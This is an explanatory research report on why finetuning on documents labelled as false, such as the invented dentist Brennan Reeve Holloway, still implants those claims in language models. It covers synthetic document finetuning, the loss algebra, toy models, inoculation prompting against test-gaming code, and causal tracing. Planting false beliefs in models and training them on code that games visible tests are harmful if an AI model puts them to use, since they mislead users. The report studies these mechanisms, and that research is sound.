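# Why next-token prediction may fail to discount content learned under a frame

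## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of documents. Many of those documents, such as novels, satire, reports of rumours and retracted newspaper articles, contain claims that nobody should take as true. A human reader usually has a frame, which is any marker that shows how to take a text, such as "this is fiction" or "the following is false". A framed document is a training document with a frame before, after or around its claims. Researchers have begun to ask what happens when a model trains on framed documents and a user then asks about their subject without including a frame.

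Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on thousands of generated articles about Brennan Reeve Holloway, a fictional dentist in Portland. Each article had a warning before and after it that its contents were untrue. If a user then asks the trained model, in a plain question, when Holloway's practice opens, the model may answer that Holloway is a fictional character. This is discounting, which means learning what a framed document says without treating its claims as true once the frame is absent. The model may instead supply opening hours. Penman's scoring counts such an answer as absorbing the claim, even if the model never says outright that Holloway exists, and this report treats it as a sign of belief. Ordinary training on framed documents mostly leads to belief, an effect that Mayne and colleagues (2026), whose work Penman reports, named Negation Neglect.

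Holloway, the invented dentist, makes a cleaner test than a real person would. Another of Penman's scenarios has the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and a model can reject that story using what it learned earlier about Sheeran and sprinting. It has no earlier information about Holloway. If it later describes his career and adds that he is fictional, it must have learned both from the training documents. A model that answers "I have no information about this person" is not discounting the documents' claims, because it has not learned them.

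### How a model learns from a document

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses the 50,257-token vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These are called conditional probabilities because they depend on all the text so far. A model that has trained on the articles should give "dentist" a high probability after "Brennan Reeve Holloway is a Portland" and almost none after "Portland is a city in".

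Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, averaged over the text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. A token adds about 0.01 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.99, about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The formula has no term for truth, so a true sentence and a false one produce the same loss if the model predicts their tokens equally well.

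The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A gradient step moves all the trainable weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of text. Training consists of many such steps, and Penman's longer runs took 656.

After training, a model can draw on information in its weights and in its context window. The weights are the same in every conversation. The context window is the text available to the model when it makes a prediction, including the user's question, earlier turns and any documents the user has pasted in. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the statement that Argentina's men are football's world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that final has the old champion in its weights, and a user can put the new one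 in the context window.

For Holloway, the difficulty lies entirely in the difference between the weights and the context window. During training on the articles, the warnings were in the context window with the claims. When the user asks about opening hours, the window holds only the question, so any effect the warnings still have must come through the weights.

Developers train models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, which uses general text from many sources. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. Most experiments on framed documents use finetuning because it takes relatively little compute and is easy to control. Many of them train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze an original weight matrix $W_0$ and add the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer with input $x$ computes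 $W_0x + BAx$. The adapter's rank, which is the small inner dimension of the product $BA$, limits how far the adapter can change the layer.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is the usual way to implant a chosen claim in a model. The experimenter has another model write many documents that all assume the claim, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum threads, and then finetunes the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used 40,000 such documents for each claim, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Standard SDF uses no disclaimers, because its purpose is to implant the claim. Experiments on discounting add a frame to the same kind of document and test whether finetuning still implants the claim.

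### Reading, reproducing and discounting

A person who finishes a novel understands that it was fiction, can retell the plot, and does not act as if the story were true. People do all three so reliably that we can usually infer one from another, but that inference is unsafe for language models because they can do one without the others.

Reading a frame means using it while it is in the context window. Current models do this well. When Slocum and colleagues asked models directly whether documents with a disclaimer were trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false. Penman used the same ability to produce examples of good answers. Given a framing instruction and a paragraph about an invented polymer called Crysolene-7, the untrained Qwen3-8B could report the material's supposed tensile strength of 48 gigapascals and add that neither the polymer nor its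 discoverer was real. So when the same model fails to discount after training, it is unlikely to be because it can't understand the warning.

Reproducing a framed document means giving high probability to its tokens, both the warning and the claims, and this is exactly what the next-token loss measures. Zhou and Zhang studied reproduction by having models memorise random sequences of tokens, and counted a sequence as memorised only if the model could generate all of it. A random sequence is neither true nor false, so a model can reproduce one perfectly without treating it as either. Similarly, a model might recite the warning and the biography from an article about Holloway without a mistake, and we would still not know how it would answer somebody looking for a dentist.

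Discounting concerns only what the model does afterwards, in contexts where nobody has supplied the frame. Success at reading or reproducing does not establish it, and neither does a failure to state the claim. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught models invented capitals in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". Some of these models completed that sentence almost without error but almost never gave the answer after "- Capital of X:". The fact was in the weights, but the list form did not elicit it. An experimenter who tried only that form might have wrongly concluded that the model had never learned the claim or had set it aside.

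### What counts as belief

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, say a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if the fact were true. This report uses the word in the same sense, but also requires the behaviour to be consistent across direct questions, indirect tasks and when the model is challenged.

A false claim from the experiments of Slocum and colleagues illustrates the condition. They trained a model on documents saying that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. A direct question would be what temperature to bake a cake at. An indirect task might be to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, where the claim matters but the user never mentions it. A challenge can be an instruction to reason from first principles, or four turns of debate with a second model that argues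 against the claim.

Direct questions alone are a poor guide to whether a model believes a claim. When Slocum and colleagues told a model in its prompt to pretend that a false claim was true, it scored well on direct questions but badly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Another model, finetuned on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. It seems better to treat belief in this sense as a matter of degree than to classify such a model as either believing the law or not.

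Studies usually report a belief rate, the share of a model's answers that treat the claim as true. They score answers in different ways, so the same rate can mean different things, and comparing studies is risky. Slocum and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the true one, and left out ambiguous answers. Sutradhar and Roger, who supplied their false facts in the prompt, counted an answer only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. Penman sorted answers into absorbed, resisted, resisted with a mention of where the claim came from, and incoherent.

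None of this assumes that a language model has a mind. Philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every internal state that represents the world is a belief, because beliefs are correct when they are true and other states have other standards of correctness. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) finds it somewhat plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but judges the evidence inconclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. A behavioural definition can leave these questions open, because a model that sends a patient to Holloway's surgery has given a wrong answer whichever theory of belief is right.

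The behavioural definition requires a model's answers to be consistent with one another, and whether they are is an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. They tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicted the rest. It did so well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. Their cases involved uncertain outcomes rather than implanted claims, so the result may not apply here. Still, much of the work on framed documents uses small models, and we should be somewhat cautious about saying that one of them believes something on the basis of a few questions.

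### Two accounts of what training leaves behind

Suppose training on the framed articles has changed the model's weights so that it can now produce Holloway's biography. Two accounts of that change lead to different predictions about how the model will answer the plain question.

One account is context-independent storage, in which the weights come to hold an association between the name and the biography that the name triggers in any context. The warning was present during training but is not part of the trigger. This account draws support from work, summarised by Jang and colleagues, that locates facts in particular layers of the network that function somewhat like a lookup table. If the account is right, the plain question will bring out the biography much as the framed article did, and the model will state it as fact.

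The rival account is context-gated recall, in which a model recalls a learned association only in contexts similar to the one where it learned it. Zhou and Zhang found that models that had learned a sequence within encyclopedia text were much worse at completing it within children's stories, and they suspect that the models had tied the knowledge to the format. If a warning works like a format, a model should be worse at recalling Holloway's biography without it.

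An experimenter can therefore distinguish context-independent storage from context-gated recall by asking the same question both without the frame and with it restored. A model that gives the biography in both conditions fits context-independent storage, while one that gives it only with the frame restored fits context-gated recall. If the biography appears in neither condition, the model may have learned nothing, or the question may have the wrong form, as with the list of capitals. Intermediate results are possible, and the answer may vary by claim and by model.

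Context-gated recall would not be enough for discounting. A model that recalls Holloway only when the warning is present should produce nothing about him without it. To label him fictional without the warning, the model needs an association between his name and his fictional status that does not depend on the frame. Weights can hold such an association. Penman built a module that alters the gradients during finetuning, and models trained with it labelled the planted content fictional about 91 per cent of the time with no frame in the prompt. The remaining question is why ordinary training on framed documents so seldom produces such weights.

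It also matters which part of the context gates recall. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, recall depended heavily on the last few words before the answer, while putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request did not change which wordings worked. A warning might have a different effect from unrelated text. But if the wording just before the answer is what matters, recall could depend strongly on context and a disclaimer at the top of the document could still fail to restrain it. The model would then give Holloway's opening hours when a question ended like a sentence in the articles.

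## The argument from the training objective

Training on the Holloway articles could produce a model that gives his biography only after a warning, or one that gives it in every context. If both predict the articles equally well, they have the same next-token loss, so a developer can't tell from a falling loss which model training is producing. Their losses would differ only if the training data included text that one model predicts better than the other.

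### What a framed document constrains

Let a framed document consist of a frame $f$, a subject $s$ and a claim $c$, in that order: the warning, Holloway's name and his opening hours. A language model's probability for a sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each part after the parts before it, so the negative logarithm splits into a sum:

$$-\log p_\theta(f,s,c) = -\log p_\theta(f) - \log p_\theta(s\mid f) - \log p_\theta(c\mid f,s)$$

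The first two terms fall as the model gets better at writing warnings and at naming Holloway after one. Only the last term involves the claim. Let $q(c\mid f,s)$ be the frequency with which claim $c$ follows that frame and subject in the training data. The average of the last term over the data is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{claim}} = \mathbb{E}_{f,s}\Big[H\big(q(\cdot\mid f,s)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid f,s)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid f,s)\big)\Big]$$

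The entropy $H$ is the unpredictability of the data, which no model can remove, so training can reduce only the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $p_\theta(c\mid f,s)$ equals $q(c\mid f,s)$. The expression does not include $p_\theta(c\mid s)$, the probability that matters when somebody asks a plain question.

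The model computes separate predictions for a prompt that opens with Holloway's name and one that opens with a warning, because they are different strings. Determining one prediction therefore need not help determine the other. It would help if $p(c\mid s)$ were an average of $p(c\mid f,s)$ over all possible frames, as it would be if a plain question were a framed text whose frame was unobserved.

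A gated solution, which gives the claim a probability of 0.99 after the warning and 0.02 without it, has the same loss on framed documents as an ungated solution, which gives it 0.99 in both cases. Adding more framed documents does not favor either solution, because each one constrains only the probability of the claim after the warning. Which solution training reaches therefore depends on the optimizer's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions sooner than others that fit equally well. The equal loss shows that training permits belief in the claim, but it does not explain why belief is the usual result.

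Penman's tentative guess about that further cause is that models neglect the frame because it has so few tokens compared with the document. The split above gives some reason to doubt this. A longer warning adds terms to $-\log p_\theta(f)$, which concern how well the model predicts warnings, but the claim's own term keeps the same form. A trainer can even drop $-\log p_\theta(f)$, as Sutradhar and Roger did by excluding the text before each document from the loss, and the model still learns the claim conditionally on that text.

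### When a gate lowers the loss

The situation changes once the data contain unframed documents that disagree with the framed ones. Take a corpus of 1,000 documents about one subject. In 900 of them a frame precedes claim A, and in the other 100 there is no frame and the text asserts an incompatible claim B. (The numbers are this report's own illustration and come from no experiment.)

A model that ignores the frame must give A the same probability $p$ in every document. Its total loss on the claims is $-900\ln p - 100\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.9$. At that point the average loss is

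$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

nats per document, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Over the corpus this comes to 325 nats. A gated model can predict A after the frame and B without it, which brings the loss close to zero. Now remove the 100 unframed documents. The model that ignores the frame can move $p$ towards 1, and there is no loss left for a gate to save.

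A gate reduces the average loss per document by the mutual information between frame and claim, which is how much knowing the frame reduces uncertainty about the claim. This reduction is zero if the claim never varies, but it grows quickly once contradictions appear. With 900 framed documents and one unframed contradiction, a gate reduces the total loss by about 7.8 nats, and with ten contradictions by about 55. A few contradictions have a disproportionate effect because a model that is nearly certain of A incurs a large loss each time B appears.

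However, the loss does not require the gate to respond to the warning, because any feature that separates the two groups of documents works equally well. If all the framed documents are news reports and all the unframed ones are encyclopedia entries, a model can reduce its loss by the same 325 nats by responding to the format. It may then assert A in answer to a plain question phrased like a news report.

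Sutradhar and Roger came fairly close to testing whether a reason to gate makes a difference. Each training document followed a tag stating the false fact that the document assumed, and they wanted the model to believe the fact only when the tag was present. When they trained on the tagged documents alone, they still measured a leak without the tag of 0.56 at the lowest of three learning rates, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. To fix this, they added ordinary instructions, answered by the original model, in which the tag was absent, empty or irrelevant to the question. In a separate comparison of learning rates, apparently with this fuller mixture, belief without the tag stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate but rose at both higher rates.

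This agrees with the calculation, because the examples without the tag meant that a gate could lower the loss. It also indicates that this benefit is not always enough to produce a gate, since the learning rate mattered too. But the tag asserted the fact, whereas a disclaimer denies it. The comparison also applies to Holloway only if the leak was belief in claims the model had trained on, rather than a general readiness to accept false premises in a question.

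### How the subject and the frame share the credit

A second illustration, again this report's own, shows how an optimizer with no special bias towards ungated storage can still produce a good deal of it. Suppose that the model's probability for a claim is $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where the logit $z$ is

$$z = -4 + w_s + w_f F$$

The $-4$ is a fixed prior from earlier training. The subject weight $w_s$ applies whenever the subject appears. The frame weight $w_f$ applies only when the frame is present ($F=1$ if it is, $F=0$ if not). Both weights start at zero, so the claim's initial probability is 1.8 per cent.

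On a framed document, the gradient of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$ with respect to both $w_s$ and $w_f$, so the two weights rise together. If training stops when the framed logit reaches 6, a probability of 99.75 per cent, the weights add up to 10, so each is 5. Without the frame, the logit is $-4+5=1$, a probability of 73 per cent. With equal learning rates, the unframed logit always ends halfway between the prior and the framed logit.

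A real network can also learn a feature that responds to the combination of subject and frame, which we can represent by a joint weight that acts only when both are present. Three weights now share the required 10. Two of them act only when the frame is present, so the probability without the frame is about 34 per cent. The leak is smaller, but the claim is still nearly twenty times as probable as before training.

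If the training data also includes one unframed denial of the claim for every framed document, the framed documents push the subject weight up and the denials push it down. At first the upward push is stronger, and the unframed probability climbs to around 10 per cent. The upward push fades as the model learns to predict the framed documents well. The denials then drive the subject weight below zero, while the frame weight and the joint weight compensate for it in framed documents. By the time the framed logit reaches 6, the leak has gone and the unframed probability is about half of one per cent, lower than before training.

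| Version of the toy model, trained to a framed logit of 6 | Subject weight | Logit without frame | Probability without frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Subject and frame weights, equal rates | 5 | 1 | 73% |
| Subject weight learns three times as fast | 7.5 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Equal rates, prior of −8 | 7 | −1 | 27% |
| Equal rates, joint weight added | 3.3 | −0.7 | 34% |
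| Joint weight and unframed denials | −1.3 | −5.3 | 0.5% |

Two variants in the table alter the learning rates or the prior. If the subject weight learns faster than the frame weight, most of the change remains when the frame is removed. A claim leaks less if the model initially gives it a very low probability, because the subject weight starts lower and still covers only half the distance.

In this toy model, framing many different subjects in the same way does not teach the frame's meaning. If the same warning precedes articles about a dentist, a singer and a polymer, it does not by itself predict the dentist's opening hours, so the other articles keep the weight from the warning alone to those hours small. The subject weight and the joint weight then divide the 10 between them, and the unframed probability is again 73 per cent.

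The toy model also suggests why a gated solution might not last. If training reaches $w_s=0$ and $w_f=10$, the loss is tiny but not zero, so further framed documents keep pushing both weights slightly upward. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The gated solution has the same loss as one where both weights are 5, but its sum of squared weights is 100 rather than 50, so decay favours sharing. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found something similar in real models, where a solution that respected the frame existed but finetuning eventually moved away from it. The toy model is consistent with that report but does not establish the cause.

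These percentages depend on which features a model already has and how fast the weight on each one is learned, and the illustration assumes both. They are not forecasts for an actual language model, which has no single weight for either Holloway or warnings.

### Where the disclaimer stands

So far the warning has always come first. If it comes last, the conditional probabilities fall in a different order:

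$$-\log p_\theta(s,c,f) = -\log p_\theta(s) - \log p_\theta(c\mid s) - \log p_\theta(f\mid s,c)$$

The middle term is now the unframed probability itself. A document with only a closing disclaimer directly trains $p_\theta(c\mid s)$ upward rather than leaving it free. A left-to-right model has already predicted the opening hours when the disclaimer arrives. The loss on the disclaimer sends gradients back through the network's earlier computations, but those gradients improve its prediction of the disclaimer. A model can learn from such articles that a disclaimer tends to follow this biography. It might then recite Holloway's hours and, if the text ran long enough, add that none of it was true, but in a chat it would probably stop after the hours.

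A negation inside the sentence changes the words the model learns to predict. After "Ed Sheeran", a text that denies his Olympic victory continues with "did not win", and a model can't predict that text well without raising the probability of those words. It therefore learns to produce the denial even without a frame. A warning at the top of the page, by contrast, leaves every token of "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres" unchanged. The sample warning that Penman prints refers only to "the described achievement", without naming the person or the event. Even a negation inside the sentence may not be harmless, since it still puts Sheeran and the 100 metres together, and an indirect question might bring out the link without the "not".

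Repetition also matters, because transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can copy from their context. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) describes the standard mechanism, which is called an induction head. When a token recurs, attention finds its previous occurrence and copies the token that followed it. When an article first gives Holloway's hours, the model can predict them only from its weights, but when the article repeats them, the model can copy them from the earlier mention.

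The gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose $p$ is 0.01 at the first mention of the hours and 0.95 at each of nine later ones. The first mention then contributes 0.99 and the other nine together 0.45. Most of the pressure to store the hours would come from the first mention, before a warning halfway down the page. The effect is probably weaker in practice. Synthetic documents tend to paraphrase and add new details, which a model cannot just copy, and every new article starts with an empty context.

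### Warnings that leave the claim unpredicted

If copying reduces what the weights have to learn, a frame could protect a model by making the claim predictable. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar training technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They finetuned models on data with a known flaw, such as code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs, and added an instruction to each training prompt that asked for that flaw. They left the instruction out at test time, and the models showed less of the flaw than models trained on the same data without the instruction.

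Their explanation compares how much training changes a trait $T$ in two contexts, the neutral context $C_0$ and the context $C_s$ that contains the added instruction. For an initial model $M_0$ and a model $M$ trained under the instruction, they define

$$k = \frac{T(M,C_0)-T(M_0,C_0)}{T(M,C_s)-T(M_0,C_s)}$$

$k$ is 1 if everything the model learned under the instruction carries over to the neutral context, and 0 if nothing does. Measured in logits, $k$ is one half in the toy model with two equal weights and one third in the version with a joint weight. Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ for GPT-4.1 mini, using eight traits such as brevity and playfulness in four combinations of training data and instruction. Their estimates were consistently close to 1, and slightly lower where training had a large effect.

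That is bad news for gating. The instruction did not confine the learning to its own context, and it helped mainly by leaving less to learn. A model that already writes the flawed code on request has little reason to change when it trains on more of it. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a paper from June 2026, expresses the same idea as a difference of log-probabilities, which for a frame and a claim would be

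$$A_f(c) = \log p_0(c\mid f,s) - \log p_0(c\mid s)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before training. As *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains it, whatever the prompt makes likely, the remaining update need not supply.

For a general warning, $A_f(c)$ is likely to be small. "The following is false" may raise the probability of odd claims, but it does not help predict that the dentist opens at eight or that bakers use 450 °F. Nearly the whole update remains, and a $k$ close to 1 would carry nearly all of it over to the plain question. In this respect a warning resembles the control prompts of Wichers and colleagues, such as an instruction not to write code in C#, which protected models much less than prompts that requested the flaw. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), likewise found that only prompts with an appropriate meaning worked. It adds that inoculated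 models might learn to show the trait only when a trigger is present, which would be a gate.

This evidence is by analogy, because it concerns styles and coding habits rather than facts about dentists. Sutradhar and Roger's tagged documents also count somewhat against it. Their tag stated the false fact, which should have made the fact easy to predict, but training on those documents alone still leaked badly, possibly because a document of several hundred words contains much that a one-sentence tag does not.

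### What an ideal predictor would do

A good reply to all this is that a very good predictor of text would work out who is writing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs how its words follow one another. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the text so far and average its predictions over the concepts that remain plausible. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats in-context learning as inference over concepts acquired in pretraining.

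Let the hidden variable be the kind of source, $z$, with storytellers and reporters as the possible values. Then

$$p(c\mid s) = \sum_z p(c\mid s,z)\,p(z\mid s)$$

The warning on an article is strong evidence that a storyteller wrote it. An ideal predictor trained on 10,000 framed articles about Holloway would therefore change its predictions of what storytellers write about him and leave its predictions of what reporters write almost unchanged. It would discount the articles when asked a plain question in a setting where answers are normally truthful.

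This reply also shows a weakness in the first worked example, which counted only the documents about one subject. Pretraining text covers many subjects on which labelled fiction and plain reporting disagree, so the mutual information between frame and claim is positive across the whole text. A model could learn the general rule from those subjects and apply it to Holloway, even though the data contain no disagreement about Holloway.

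*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence that models learn about kinds of sources. The researchers suggest that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that models group these writers into a truthful "persona". When they finetuned the Alpaca model on truthful answers to some questions, its share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Finetuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent.

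They tested the idea more directly with invented arithmetic. Each equation began with a token for the agent that had produced it, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might be 5 for a truthful agent and 1 for an untruthful one. Small transformers were trained on three operators per agent, then tested on how those agents would use a fourth. When other agents in the data were consistently truthful or untruthful, the models correctly extended an agent's behavior to the new operator. When truthfulness was scattered among agents, no clear pattern emerged, and the models produced untruthful continuations for the most truthful agent.

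In the consistent setting, simple classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the network's internal state just before it answered. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computed both and then selected one according to the agent. This shows that next-token training can produce a working gate. But the training data strongly favored one, because agents disagreed about each operator and a token identified the speaker. They note that the same hypothesis implies models could not generalize to contexts where the training data contain no truthful statements. Holloway is such a case if the model has not already learned the general rule.

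Even an ideal predictor might state the claims. Suppose storytellers write 1 per cent of unlabelled text and reporters write the rest, and that Holloway's name appears in one in a thousand of the storytellers' documents but only one in a million of the reporters'. By Bayes' rule, an unlabelled text that names him has about a 91 per cent probability of coming from a storyteller. The name itself then acts as a frame, and the best prediction for the next words is the invented biography, even though that would be a poor answer to a patient. To discount the story, the model must treat the question as a sign that the next words will come from someone answering truthfully.

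### Where gradient descent may depart from the ideal

Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Their proof also requires the right concept to be distinguishable, which means roughly that the examples in the prompt must provide more evidence for it than the prompt's unnatural format removes. A ten-word question about a dentist provides little evidence. In their experiments on artificial data, larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Pretraining loss therefore did not determine how a model behaved on prompts unlike its training text, and the loss on framed documents leaves this undetermined too.

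Each finetuning step changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss fastest, and earlier training affects the step only through what the current weights already encode. This differs from a Bayesian update, in which an ideal predictor would interpret each new article in light of everything it had read before. If a model has a strong internal feature for "this is fiction", finetuning may route the new claim through that feature, but it may equally well strengthen a direct link from the name to the claim.

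Theory gives some reason to expect direct links to form first. Chen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which a trigger token was followed either by a fixed generic token or by a token that varied between sequences and could be predicted only from earlier in the same sequence. The models learned to predict the generic token within a few steps and to look up the varying token later. In a simplified model, they proved that after one gradient step, the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, has a clear signal for the generic token from a modest number of examples. The corresponding signal in the attention layer, which moves information between positions, is weaker by a factor of the vocabulary size $N$ and needs on the order of $N$ examples to stand out from the noise.

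A warning at the top of an article can influence a claim much further down only through attention. If the model first learns a direct link from Holloway's name to his biography, the loss falls, and so does the gradient that might have built a gate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the slower mechanism did develop, but the loss could not fall far without it.

The parallel is loose because their fast associations depend only on the last token, as when "the" follows "in". They class predicting "Spain" after "Madrid is located in" as the slower kind of prediction, because it combines a subject with a relation. Recalling Holloway's opening hours would be the slower kind too. The result supports a general expectation that models learn simple dependencies before complicated ones, but it does not establish that a link from name to claim is simple enough to be learned first.

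### Testable predictions

The argument predicts the following for models trained on framed documents.

1. Unframed documents that contradict the claims about the same subject should reduce belief sharply, even in small numbers. The same number of unframed documents about other subjects should do much less.
2. With fully context-independent storage, restoring the warning before a question should hardly change how often the model gives the claim. If subject and frame share the credit, the claim should be more probable with the warning than without it, and in both cases more probable than before training.
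3. A disclaimer after the article should protect least, a warning before it somewhat better, and negation within each sentence best.
4. Making a general warning longer should help little. Penman's guess about the number of tokens implies that it should help.
5. A warning that spells out the false claim should protect better than a general warning of the same length, and the value of $A_f(c)$ before training should predict how much better.
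6. Deleting word-for-word repetitions of a claim within articles should barely reduce belief. Deleting an equal number of first mentions should reduce it more.
7. Belief without the frame should grow with further training on the framed documents, and should be weaker for claims that the untrained model finds very improbable.
8. A model trained on articles with closing disclaimers should often add a disclaimer of its own if it continues writing for long enough after stating the claim.
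9. Suppose a model first trains on many subjects with both framed claims and unframed denials, and then on framed documents alone about a new subject. If it has learned a general rule about sources, it should discount the new claims. If it has learned only a separate gate for each subject, it should believe them.

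## Evidence from inside the network: where facts are stored

Most of those predictions concern a model's answers, but context-independent storage would also mean that Holloway's name alone triggers certain weights in the network. Researchers have been looking for such weights for several years, mostly using true facts from pretraining, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle.

### Causal tracing

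A transformer keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for each token, and the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer add to it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked which of these hidden states carry a fact.

Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as they enter the network, which usually spoils the answer. The restoration run keeps the noise but puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

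$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,h}(o) - P_{*}(o)$$

Here $o$ is the correct answer, the asterisk marks the noisy input, and $h$ is the restored state. A large effect means this state alone carried enough information about the subject to recover the answer.

They applied the method to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. States just before the answer also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the answer has to pass through them. At the end of the subject's name, the feed-forward contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contribution at 1.6.

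Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network receive a vector that encodes the subject and output stored information about that subject. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. The researchers describe the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory of keys and values. For example, if the key $k$ is the vector that represents "Space Needle", the value $v = Wk$ represents its properties. One matrix can hold many such pairs if their keys differ enough.

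To test this account, they used a method called ROME to write new facts directly into $W$. ROME gives a chosen key a new value, such as one that puts the Space Needle in Paris, while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases, which included unrelated text before the request. So weights can hold an association that a name triggers in new contexts.

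That does not show that ordinary training produces one. Meng and colleagues found that the key varies with the text before the name, so they averaged it over 50 short random prefixes before writing the fact. In the Holloway articles, a warning always precedes the name, so training on them involves no such averaging. Causal tracing does not test for a gate either. It adds noise only to the subject, and its prompts contain no frame, so it can show that an answer depends on the name but not that it depends only on the name.

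### The dispute over location

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and found that editing did not work best where tracing located a fact, although it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in that model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

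They then made the editing task as similar to tracing as possible by training the model to give the correct answer to a noisy input. Tracing still explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation. Edits to the usual layers worked even for facts that tracing located well outside them.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so an edit in one layer can override what the others add. On this view, tracing shows where information is during a computation, but a successful ROME edit shows only that intervening at a layer works, which is weak evidence that the original fact was there. Facts could still be stored independently of context, since that requires the name to be the trigger, whichever layer responds. But the edits do not confirm where ordinary training puts facts.

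A more serious problem for the account is that a fact's location may depend on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) argues more generally that some facts have no fixed set of neurons, and proposes that the query determines which neurons a model uses. If so, the name in the prompt is only part of what triggers recall of the fact.

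The dispute remains unsettled. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing results correlated strongly with the best layers to edit in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33). Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, as *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does for layers 3 to 10 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still counts the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts.

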